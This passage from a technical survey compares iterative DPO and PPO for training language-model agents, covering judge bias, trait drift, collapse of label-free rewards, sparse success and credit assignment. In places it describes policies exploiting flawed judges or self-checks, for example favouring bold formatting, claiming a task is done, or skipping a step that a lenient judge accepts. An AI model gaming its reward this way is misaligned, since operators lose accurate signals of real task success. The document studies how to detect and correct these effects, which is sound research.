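After its first 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO was about as biased as offline DPO after all 60,000. The later increase in bias therefore came from fresh outputs rather than more data. PPO also exploited the bias, so switching to PPO wouldn't solve the problem.

The length-corrected win rate more than tripled while the bias spread. Some of that increase may reflect a preference for formatting, since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 89.5% of otherwise identical pairs. An operator would at first see good scores from both the training judge and the benchmark. Counting surface features in each round's outputs would expose the bias earliest. For an agent, these features might include confident closing statements that the task is done.

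Similar effects appear in later work without deliberate contamination. In the sample answers in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), DPO with an uncorrected reward model produced longer texts with more bold type and paragraphs.

Correcting the reward model works better than discarding data. When Zhang and colleagues deleted all pairs with formatted answers, they lost 57% of their data and got a worse reward model. They did better by giving the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalising any correlation between the quality score and the formatting. This cut its preference for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

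A policy that judges itself can also change its biases as it trains. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studied reinforcement learning with self-made rewards and found that most reward errors favoured wrong answers, and that these errors did more damage than failing to reward right ones. If the reward follows the policy's confidence, the reward for a mistake grows as the policy becomes more confident in it. Freezing the judge breaks this loop, but according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a judge that never improves eventually provides little useful training signal and makes the policy more likely to exploit its flaws.

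### Traits can grow without a judge

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used no judge. They first gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle, the newest model wrote the chosen answers, the initial model wrote the rejected ones, and DPO continued from the newest weights. This imitates users who always prefer the latest version.

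With only 40 to 160 preference pairs per cycle, optimism and mysticism grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. Taking the rejected answers from the model of two cycles earlier, instead of the initial model, didn't prevent the growth. Training the model simply to imitate its own outputs rarely amplified a trait, and when it did, the text usually became less coherent.

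Restarting each cycle from the initial model's weights mostly stopped traits from growing under DPO. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, it levelled off after the second cycle. Restarting limits how far training can drift, but it also discards what the model learned in earlier cycles, so the model has to relearn it from the latest pairs.

Roe and colleagues take rejected answers from the initial model, much as Temporal Self-Rewarding does. This keeps the contrast large but also rewards any difference from the initial model. Temporal Self-Rewarding does check scores, which should help if the judge doesn't share the trait. Its final answers averaged 2,063 characters, compared with 1,324 before DPO and 1,882 for ordinary self-rewarding.

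This kind of drift is easy to miss. In most runs where optimism grew, coherence scores stayed high and the model's next words became less predictable, so a check for entropy collapse would have found nothing. In one run with the mystical trait, the clearest early sign would have been the collapse in average sentence length by the fourth cycle. These tests used twelve questions per trait and no multi-turn tasks.

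### When rounds stop changing the model

Training can also stall because the pairs are too easy to tell apart. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, studied SPIN, which always uses a human-written answer as the chosen output and the model's own answer as the rejected one. After the first round, the log-probabilities of the model's answers barely changed from one round to the next and remained far from those of the human answers.

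One proposed explanation for the weak training signal in SPIN is a large initial margin between the two answers, which would leave little loss and a small gradient. The loss function doesn't quite support this, because SPIN refreshes its reference model every round, so the DPO margin starts at zero even when the two answers' log-probabilities are far apart. A better explanation may be that the model quickly learns to tell human style from its own. Once training has raised the human answer's log-probability by 30 relative to that of the model's answer, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 3, and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05.

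DNPO adds random noise to the reference model's token scores for the rejected answer. A small network learns how much noise to add to reduce the margin, while the policy learns to increase the margin. If the noise lowers the rejected answer's reference log-probability by 20, that answer's gain rises by 20, the margin falls from 0 to −2, and the gradient weight rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The policy therefore keeps learning from a pair that would otherwise have stopped contributing to training.

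DNPO also uses GPT-4o-mini to choose the winner of each pair instead of always preferring the human answer, because GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal to or better than the human ones. With Zephyr-7B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 0.587 to 0.612 in three DNPO rounds after an initial SPIN round. SPIN alone reached 0.596 in its first round, then fell back to roughly its starting level. When tested separately, the noise and the relabelling each improved on SPIN.

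DNPO's diagnosis may be more useful for label-free agents than its remedy, because the method needs human answers and a stronger judge, and noise can't supply information that the verdicts lack. An agent that always trains against expert runs could stall in the same way, and this may have contributed to ETO's decline over repeated rounds. In a stalled agent, the margin would grow quickly within each round, but the next round's outputs would hardly change. When chosen and rejected outputs have grown alike, the margin should instead grow slowly. More noise would then make things worse by giving more weight to unreliable verdicts.

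### When label-free training collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests of training without correct answers. The tests used policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, on single-turn mathematics. The rewards came from the model's own majority votes or from four measures of its confidence.

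A small Qwen model trained on majority votes for about 17,000 problems at first matched one trained on correct answers. Later, the vote-trained model's agreement with the vote kept rising while its accuracy fell. Tuning the settings only delayed the collapse, and even the most stable configuration failed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes over the data.

Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Rewards based on majority voting and a measure called self-certainty also deteriorated, but more slowly.

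To see how training affects the answer to a single problem, He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed between right and wrong.

Over 600 updates, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one test by He and colleagues, nearly all of the 32 majority votes were wrong, yet accuracy on other mathematics problems still rose. The majority-vote method PC-Dr.DPO collapsed even though it trained on only the 30 questions of AIME 2025, but that experiment measured accuracy on the training questions themselves. In He and colleagues' test, the votes on the training problems also ended up entirely wrong. A policy can memorise a few wrong answers without losing its general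 ability, but this doesn't help an operator who needs those particular tasks done.

### What carries over to DPO

He and colleagues explain the collapse with the formula that underlies DPO. If only the majority answer earns a reward of 1, a round trained to convergence multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. Repeating this from each new policy drives the answer's probability towards 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. The argument doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it should carry over to an online DPO loop that refreshes its reference model. A fixed reference limits the effect only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$, an answer given in 30% of attempts rises to 54% and stops there. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises above 99.9% even with a fixed reference.

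| Finding with policy gradients | Does it carry over to DPO? |
|---|---|
| Training strengthens the initial majority answer | Yes, under the same assumptions |
| Confidence can rise while accuracy falls | Yes; PC-Dr.DPO showed this when the initial votes were mostly wrong |
| Rewarding total probability shortens answers | Probably, because DPO would usually choose the shorter answer |
| Collapse comes after about 1,000 updates | The number has no clear meaning for another loss and batch size |
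| Runs with up to 128 problems stay stable | Unknown |

The row on total probability also applies to the log-probability reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, since taking a logarithm doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher. He and colleagues didn't study models that write judgments of their own answers. Those judgments can reflect information that the answer's probability doesn't, so collapse isn't inevitable for these models, but biases in their judgments can still compound.

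The timing of the collapse might help a developer choose a starting model. He et al. define the "model collapse step" as the update at which the accuracy of the self-made reward drops below 1%. Across seven models it ranged from 14 to 195 under deliberately harsh settings, and models that lasted longer also gained more from training on correct answers. By this definition, finding the step requires the correct answers, although they describe the measure as label-free. Without those answers, an operator would first see agreement rise and entropy fall, which also happens in a healthy run.

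Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and that gives a loop new information. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions. The checks became less accurate at around 200 updates as the policy began to exploit them, then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, but its instruction-tuned version succeeded with both. The lettuce agent could similarly look at the countertop and check that the lettuce is there and cold, instead of asking itself whether the run seemed successful.

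## What rare success does to DPO and to PPO

With a sparse reward, two runs at the same task form a preference pair only if one succeeds and the other fails, so an agent that seldom succeeds gives DPO little to train on. Mathematically, PPO has a much smaller advantage over DPO than its ability to compute an update from any single run suggests. Most of the difference between the two methods depends on how well PPO's value function works.

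### How often a task produces a pair

Suppose the policy completes a task with probability $p$ and makes $K$ independent attempts. All of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$ and all succeed with probability $p^K$, so the chance of getting at least one pair is

$$u_K(p) = 1 - (1-p)^K - p^K$$

| Attempts per task | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 50% |
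| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% | 99% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 27.5% | 97% | almost 100% |

Larger groups make each task more likely to be usable, but they don't yield more usable tasks from the same number of runs. At a success rate of 1%, 960 runs give about nine usable tasks in groups of eight and about eight in groups of 32.

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the policy completes 99% of the time produces a pair as rarely as one it completes 1% of the time. An average success rate can hide this. If half the tasks are at 1% and half at 99%, the average is 50%, but groups of eight produce a pair only 7.7% of the time.

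Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all incorrect. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which also studied single answers, reports 85% at the worst point of training.

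GRPO loses the same tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not do the task. If the GRPO loss includes a KL penalty, the policy still moves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested 190 mathematics problems on which 512 attempts had all succeeded or all failed, and found that the KL term dominated the updates.

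A rare success is usually the only one in its group. At $p = 1\%$, 97% of the usable groups of eight contain exactly one successful run. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that GRPO then estimates what success looks like from that one run, with no other successes to average out its quirks. The same is true of DPO, where the run becomes the chosen output. If the agent opened three needless cupboards on its way to the lettuce, training reinforces that too.

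### What PPO learns from a failure

When the reward is 0 or 1 at the end, PPO's value function learns to estimate the probability of success from the current point, as *TPPO* (2026) explains. If the estimate is 1%, a success gets a weight of 0.99 and a failure gets −0.01.

To see how much each outcome contributes, let $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the direction that makes run $y$ more likely, and let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be its averages over successful and failed runs. Two facts connect them:

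$$p\, s_+ = \nabla p, \qquad p\, s_+ + (1-p)\, s_- = 0$$

The first holds because $p$ is the total probability of all successful runs. The second holds because the probabilities of all runs add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Together they give $(1-p)\,s_- = -\nabla p$. If the value function predicts $b$ for the whole run, the expected update has two parts:

$$\underbrace{p(1-b)\, s_+}_{\text{successes}} = (1-b)\,\nabla p, \qquad \underbrace{(1-p)(-b)\, s_-}_{\text{failures}} = b\,\nabla p$$

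The expected contributions from successes and failures always add up to the policy gradient, $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the success rate. With a baseline of $b = p = 0.01$, failures make up 99% of the runs but contribute only 1% of the expected update.

Online DPO therefore loses less than the pair frequencies suggest. When success is rare, nearly every successful run has failures in its group to pair with, so the loop discards hardly any successes. The runs it does discard are mostly failures, and PPO would have learned little from those anyway. PPO is still somewhat more flexible, because it can spread its attempts over many tasks instead of repeating each one, and its value function can apply what it learned on one task to another. If no attempt at any task succeeds, the value function's estimates fall towards zero and PPO learns nothing from the reward either.

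### The first DPO update is a policy gradient

The same two facts give the expected DPO update. Suppose that the reference model equals the current policy, so every gradient weight is one half. The chosen run is a random success and the rejected run a random failure, so the expected step on a usable pair is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(s_+ - s_-\right) = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

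With two attempts per task, a pair is available with probability $2p(1-p)$. Counting the other cases as zero, the expected step is exactly $\beta\,\nabla p$, which is the policy gradient times a constant. With $K$ attempts and one random pair per usable group, it is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{u_K(p)}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

Larger groups therefore shift weight towards tasks with very low or very high success rates. The table gives the factor multiplying $\nabla p$, relative to a task with a 50% success rate.

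| Method | $p$ = 1% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, or DPO with 2 attempts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with 8 attempts, subtracting the group average only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with 8 attempts, also dividing by the standard deviation | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| DPO with 8 attempts | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| DPO with 32 attempts | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1 |

The GRPO rows follow from an identity that Bay and Yearick prove. Many versions of GRPO divide each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group with $k$ successes out of $K$, the update is then $\sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$ times the difference between the average directions of its successes and its failures. This factor is largest when the group splits evenly. DPO multiplies the same difference by $\beta/2$ however uneven the group is, so it gives hard tasks more weight.

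Hard tasks don't dominate training despite this extra weight, because $\nabla p$ is small when $p$ is near zero. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable score determines $p$, the gradient is $p(1-p)$. With eight attempts, a task with a 1% success rate then moves the policy about 13 times less than one with a 50% success rate, even with the extra weight.

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, also conclude that DPO and GRPO have the same pairwise direction, up to positive weights, and apply this to multi-turn agents. They present DPO as less demanding because GRPO needs several fresh runs per task, but their own method also samples a group of runs from the current policy for each task.

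The equivalence holds only for the first update on fresh pairs with a correct verdict. Once the policy has moved away from the reference model, the margins differ between pairs, and so the weights do too. If the loop reuses the pairs, they no longer come from the current policy. When a loop refreshes both the generator and the reference model at every update, as in Lanchantin and colleagues' online mathematics runs, every update counts as a first update.

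The condition on the verdict is especially hard to meet when success is rare. Suppose that 1% of runs succeed and a judge mistakes 2% of failures for successes. About two thirds of the runs it marks as successful are then failures. Random mistakes at this rate cut the expected step per pair to about a third. If the judge instead always accepts a warm lettuce on the countertop, training on most of the chosen runs teaches the agent to skip the fridge.

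### Credit for individual actions

Whole-run DPO and GRPO give every action in a run the same weight, so the training signal becomes less informative as runs get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, mentions software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run.

Equal weights are correct on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward for the whole response gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens. Suppose the agent takes the lettuce in half its runs and remembers the fridge in 2% of those, so that 1% of all runs succeed. Taking the lettuce occurs in every successful run but in only about half of the failed ones, so training on many pairs makes it more likely. But this averaging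 needs many successes, and a thousand runs contain only about ten.

Some steps also add more noise than others. *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average squared size of the log-probability gradient with respect to the action scores is $1 - \sum_a \pi(a)^2$. This is 0.5 for an even choice between two actions and 0.04 for a 98–2 choice. Steps where the agent is undecided therefore get larger updates, whether or not they matter to the outcome. The paper's method strengthens updates at confident steps and weakens them at uncertain ones, and it outperformed GRPO on WebShop, ALFWorld and a search task, all multi-turn. DPO's loss contains the same log-probability gradients, so the imbalance should affect it as well.

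PPO can use its value function to give actions different weights. In the simplest form, an action's weight is the estimated chance of success after the action minus the estimated chance before it. Suppose the lettuce agent always finishes the task once the lettuce is cold.

| Action | Chance of success before | After | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lettuce | 1% | 2% | +0.01 |
| Cool it in the fridge | 2% | 100% | +0.98 |
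| Put it down warm and stop | 2% | 0% | −0.02 |

An accurate value function would identify the fridge as the decisive step. It would also reward the agent for finding the lettuce in a run that later failed, which whole-run DPO can't do. DPO comes closest to this when it compares pairs of single actions taken from the same state.

Value functions seem to be least accurate where an agent needs them most. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO on ALFWorld and WebShop by comparing its value function's ranking of actions with estimates from repeated runs. The further an action was from the end of the run, the less accurate the ranking became, until it was close to random. The value function's error also fell at first, then rose again later in training. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found a similar problem in single-turn mathematics, where the estimates stayed nearly flat through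 an answer while the true chance of success changed sharply. With flat estimates, PPO gives every action in a run about the same weight, as GRPO does.

PPO's settings can make it depend heavily on its value function's estimates. The parameter $\lambda$, commonly set to 0.95, controls how much the final reward directly affects earlier tokens. With no discounting, the reward's direct share in the weight of a token 100 places earlier is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and the value function supplies the rest. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) found that PPO failed on long single-turn reasoning with this setting and a value function initialised from a reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training started, and the answers became much shorter.

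A better value function doesn't always raise reward. *T1* (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal. Learning the value function faster made its predictions useful at step 30 instead of step 50, but the agents' reward stayed flat. In such cases, the paper suggests looking at task difficulty and at how finely the reward measures progress.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

PPO's clipping takes effect only when the loop reuses a batch, because the old and new probabilities are still equal on the first update after sampling. At a common setting, PPO stops pushing up a successful action once its probability has risen by 20%. An action that the agent takes 2% of the time can reach about 2.4% in one batch, and needs around 18 batches that contain it to reach 50%.

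DPO has no such limit. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient weight is still 0.27 after the odds of the chosen run against the rejected one have risen by a factor of 22,000. If the loop reuses its pairs, a single rare success can change the policy much more under DPO than under PPO. This speeds up learning if the success came from a good decision, but is harmful if the agent was lucky.

PPO also differs from DPO in its KL penalty, which it estimates from fresh runs, including failures. The penalty therefore restrains even actions that were never compared, which DPO can make more likely. But on a task where every run fails, the penalty can hinder PPO by pulling the agent back towards a reference model that also fails.

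### When learning a reward first needs fewer pairs

If no program supplies the reward, the main alternative to DPO is the older two-stage method, which fits a reward model to preference pairs and then runs PPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that this method can need far fewer pairs than DPO when the true reward depends on only a few features of the output. They call such a reward "sparse", but the term does not refer here to how often the agent succeeds.

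In their example, a model writes two tokens. There are $d$ features that describe the first token, but only $k$ of them affect the reward. A reward model can score the first token by itself, so it has to find only $k$ nonzero weights. DPO has to learn how attractive the first token is to the best policy, and that also depends on which second token is likely to follow:

$$\frac{r_1(y)}{\beta} + \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y)}\left[e^{r_2(y,w)/\beta}\right]$$

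Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the first token $y$ and the second token $w$. The second term depends on the reference model's behaviour and can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. The reward model's error is of order $k \log d / n$ if the fitting procedure can search for the best small set of features, and $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ with a practical procedure.

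If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$, and we ignore constants, the first procedure's error is about 29 times smaller than DPO's. With 1,000 pairs, the practical procedure has an error bound of 0.19, compared with 1 for DPO, but its bound is lower only up to about 29,000 pairs. The theorem thus supports the two-stage method mainly when pairs are scarce. In a test with GPT-2 Large and between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs of single responses, Shi and colleagues found that the reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO policy did as the number of pairs fell.

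This advantage doesn't apply to an agent in a simulator that checks the result, because there is no reward model to learn. It could matter when a slow or expensive judge provides only a few verdicts, since a reward model fitted to them can score any number of new runs.

With unlimited data, the comparison depends on what the reward model and the policy are able to represent.

| Limitation | Result |
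|---|---|
| None | Both methods reach the best policy |
| The policy can't represent the best behaviour | The two-stage method does at least as well, and online DPO can't always close the gap |
| The reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO does at least as well |
| Both are limited in the same way | The two-stage method matches offline DPO, and online DPO can beat both |

Online DPO can do better in the last case because its pairs come from the current policy, so it corrects errors in the outputs the policy now produces, whereas the two-stage method fits its reward model to older outputs. Refitting the reward model on new runs would presumably reduce online DPO's advantage. If the policy and the reward model are limited in different ways, either method can do better.

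Even without any limitation, the two methods optimise differently. Shi and colleagues show that, with a special pair-sampling method, the online DPO objective approximates the true one, but the error grows with the scale of the rewards. In their experiments, reinforcement learning's advantage over online DPO also grew with the reward scale, though they used a pairwise policy-gradient method instead of PPO. If success always beats failure in a simulator, the corresponding scale in the Bradley-Terry model is infinite, so their approximation provides no guarantee in that case.

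### Finding a first success

None of these differences helps if the agent never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this case in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a graph-search task that their starting model never solved. Methods that offered denser rewards, incentives for diversity or better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm, eventually enabled the model to solve the original task. The task was single-turn, but an agent's tasks are often easy to simplify. The lettuce agent could first learn to put any lettuce on a countertop, or start some runs already holding a cold lettuce.

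*What Broke & Why* recommends much the same, and also recommends checking before training that groups contain both successes and failures. This takes few runs, because if 400 attempts spread over the tasks all fail, the average success rate is probably below 0.75%. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) points out that choosing tasks well can only move attempts to tasks that provide a gradient, so the pool has to contain some tasks the agent can sometimes solve.

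### Exploration bonuses

Ordinary online DPO explores only through the randomness of its policy. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be very slow. In a problem they construct with two actions, where the reference model rarely takes the better one, online DPO stays well short of the best policy for at least $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds with constant probability. This bound is about six rounds at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$.

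Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss. In each round the current policy produces one run and the reference model produces another, $\tilde{y}$, and the pair joins all the earlier ones. The next policy minimises

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The first term lowers the probability of runs that the reference model would produce, which raises the probability of unfamiliar ones. If an unfamiliar run turns out well, the comparison makes it more likely, and if not, less likely. XPO provably finds a nearly optimal policy with a reasonable number of samples, even if the reference model rarely produces good runs. The proof assumes that the same actions always lead to the same states, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss.

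Unlike DPO, the bonus changes the policy even when no run has succeeded. But it doesn't distinguish promising unfamiliar runs from the rest. Most unfamiliar sequences of commands are useless, so an agent that needs ten correct commands in a row is unlikely to find them just by avoiding its usual behaviour.

Later theoretical results on such bonuses differ. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing formulations can fail to favour uncertain outputs once a KL penalty applies. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which VPO, a method closely related to XPO, keeps comparing two uncertain actions with each other and learns little about how either compares with a baseline. By contrast, *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that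 online DPO without any bonus has bounded regret, meaning that its total shortfall over all rounds is finite. That total can still be enormous when $\beta$ is small, so the result need not contradict Xie and colleagues' example.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) trains a separate exploration policy to produce outputs that differ from those in earlier comparisons. This method outperformed other preference methods on five benchmarks, but all five were single-turn.

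### Rewards for partial progress

A more informative reward can rank two failures. WebShop has one built in, which *VH-GPO* (2026) writes as

$$\text{score} = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{matched attributes} + \text{matched options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ measures whether the product is of the right kind. Suppose a shopper asks for two attributes and one option. A product of the right kind that has both attributes and an acceptable price but the wrong option scores 0.75, and one that also lacks an attribute scores 0.5. Both purchases fail, but they now make a pair.

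ALFWorld has no such score, so a developer has to write one. *From History to State* (2026) gives the agent 3 points for success, 1 for completing a subgoal, 0.5 for placing an object correctly and 0.05 for opening a suggested container it hasn't tried, and subtracts 0.01 for each step. These rules need no labels during training, but whoever writes them has to know in advance what counts as progress.

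Small penalties, such as 0.01 per step, are riskier in DPO than in PPO. Suppose two runs make no progress, and one stops after 10 steps with a score of −0.10 while the other stops after 30 with −0.30. In PPO, this difference is small compared with the 3 points for success. Standard DPO uses only the order of the scores, so it treats the shorter run as clearly better and trains the agent to give up early. Truong and colleagues' scoring rule has this risk because it subtracts up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length, then pairs the highest-scoring run with the lowest. The loop should therefore drop pairs whose scores differ only because of such penalties.

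*TRCA* (2026) keeps the outcome reward separate from the scores for individual steps. When all runs in a group have the same outcome, only the step scores affect the update.

### Step rewards learned from ranked runs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use DPO to train a second model that scores the agent's steps, and train the agent itself with reinforcement learning. Each update of their method, iStar, works as follows:

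1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and a program or reward model ranks them by outcome.
2. DPO trains the second model, $\pi_\phi$, on pairs of better and worse runs. The reference model is the agent's policy from before the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. Each action $a_t$ gets a step reward from its history $h_t$:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

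4. The program standardises the step rewards over the whole group, adds them to the usual weight for the run's outcome, and updates the agent with PPO's clipped objective.

Liu and colleagues use no KL penalty on the agent, because successful behaviour may have to differ a lot from the original model's.

The second model learns only from whole runs, so its loss constrains the sum of the step rewards in each run. It learns to tell good steps from bad ones by comparing many pairs of runs. Cooling the lettuce occurs in every successful run and hardly any failed ones, so its reward becomes large, while opening a cupboard occurs in both and gets a reward near zero.

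The table shows success rates in WebShop and in VisualSokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets. RLOO is related to GRPO and compares each run with the average of the others in its group. GiGPO compares actions taken from identical states.

| Training (7B Qwen models) | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.1% |
| PPO | 78.2% | – |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
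| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5% | 91.7% |

These scores are averages over three training runs on multi-turn tasks. In a separate comparison with one run each, RLOO scored 76.6% on WebShop and iStar scored 89.1%. iStar dropped to 82.0% when it scored individual tokens instead of whole actions, and to 81.3% when it added the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating the weights. In VisualSokoban, the puzzle's own step penalties raised RLOO from 85.9% to 87.5%, while the learned step rewards raised it to 93.0%.

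iStar still needs ranked runs. A group in which all eight attempts fail gives the second model nothing to learn from, although that model can score the steps in such a group using what it learned from other tasks. This could help an agent whose successes are concentrated in a few easy tasks, but the experiments don't test it under rare success. At the untrained models' average success rates, a group of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure 86% of the time in WebShop and 70% of the time in VisualSokoban.

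## Results of online DPO and PPO side by side

Two studies from 2024 compared DPO with PPO on tasks where a program checks the result. PPO did better than DPO in the study of programming problems and much worse in the study of household tasks. Neither study is a clean test of online DPO, because many of the chosen outputs came from a dataset or an expert instead of the policy. PPO's scores also depend heavily on its settings, and later work has used it successfully on the same household tasks.

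### Programming problems, where PPO won

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on APPS, a collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level, each with test cases. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all of its problem's tests and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, which were checked for correctness with the same tests. Both methods started from a model already trained to imitate example solutions. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved within five attempts.

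| Model | Problems | Before | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| 34B | Interview | 10.1 | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO never improved on the starting model. PPO improved the two larger models but made the 7B model worse, though less so than DPO did.

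The gap was wider on CodeContests, a harder set of problems. The model writes 1,000 programs per problem, a filter checks them against the public tests, and ten go on to the hidden tests. The 34B model solved 15.2% of the test problems before either method was applied, 3.2% after iterative DPO and 22.4% after PPO. Ordinary DPO, using correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, reduced the score to zero, and the model produced meaningless fragments of code.

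For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen output when none of the model's five programs passed the tests. On the test problems, the 34B model failed to solve 61% of introductory problems and 90% of interview problems within five attempts. If the training problems were about as hard for it, most of the chosen programs came from the dataset. The policy can then lower the loss by imitating the style of the chosen outputs, as it can with ETO's pairs of expert and agent runs.

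Another experiment with the 13B model supports this reading. DPO averaged only 0.24% over all three levels when it started from the pretrained model, without the imitation stage, and 12.8% when it started from the fine-tuned model. PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1% from the same starting points, so it depended much less on how close the model already was to the dataset's solutions. The choice of $\beta$ doesn't explain DPO's weakness, since values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave scores between 12.0% and 12.6%.

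PPO also trained for longer. It made 16 passes over the problems, and Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained DPO for a single pass because it was making the model worse. More passes over the same kind of pairs probably would not have helped DPO, but PPO had many more chances to learn from fresh attempts.

All these scores come from tests that allow several attempts per problem, so they favour a policy that keeps trying different approaches. A method that reduces this variety would look worse here than in a test with one attempt, which is usually all an agent gets when it has to book a table or send an email.

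Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiments are a fairer test of iterative DPO, because the policy generated both responses in each pair and a reward model ranked them. On a safety dataset, four rounds of iterative DPO with Llama 2 7B produced safe answers 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. PPO's answers were more helpful, however, scoring 1.69 against −2.96 for iterative DPO and −2.12 for the model before either kind of training. In general dialogue, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 questions and preferred PPO's on 36 and iterative DPO's on 28, with 36 ties, a difference that could be due to chance. These are single-turn tasks, and the reward model was trained on human preferences.

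### What PPO needed to succeed

Xu and colleagues reached the winning version of PPO by adding three changes, one after another, to a basic version. The table shows the 34B model's results in per cent.

| Training | APPS introductory, 5 attempts | APPS competition, 5 attempts | CodeContests, 10 attempts | CodeContests, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
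| With normalised advantages | 38.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| With larger batches too | 42.3 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model too | 44.4 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 21.4 |

Basic PPO cut the score on introductory APPS problems by more than half, to well below iterative DPO's 34.2%. If Xu and colleagues had tested only basic PPO, their APPS results would have favoured DPO.

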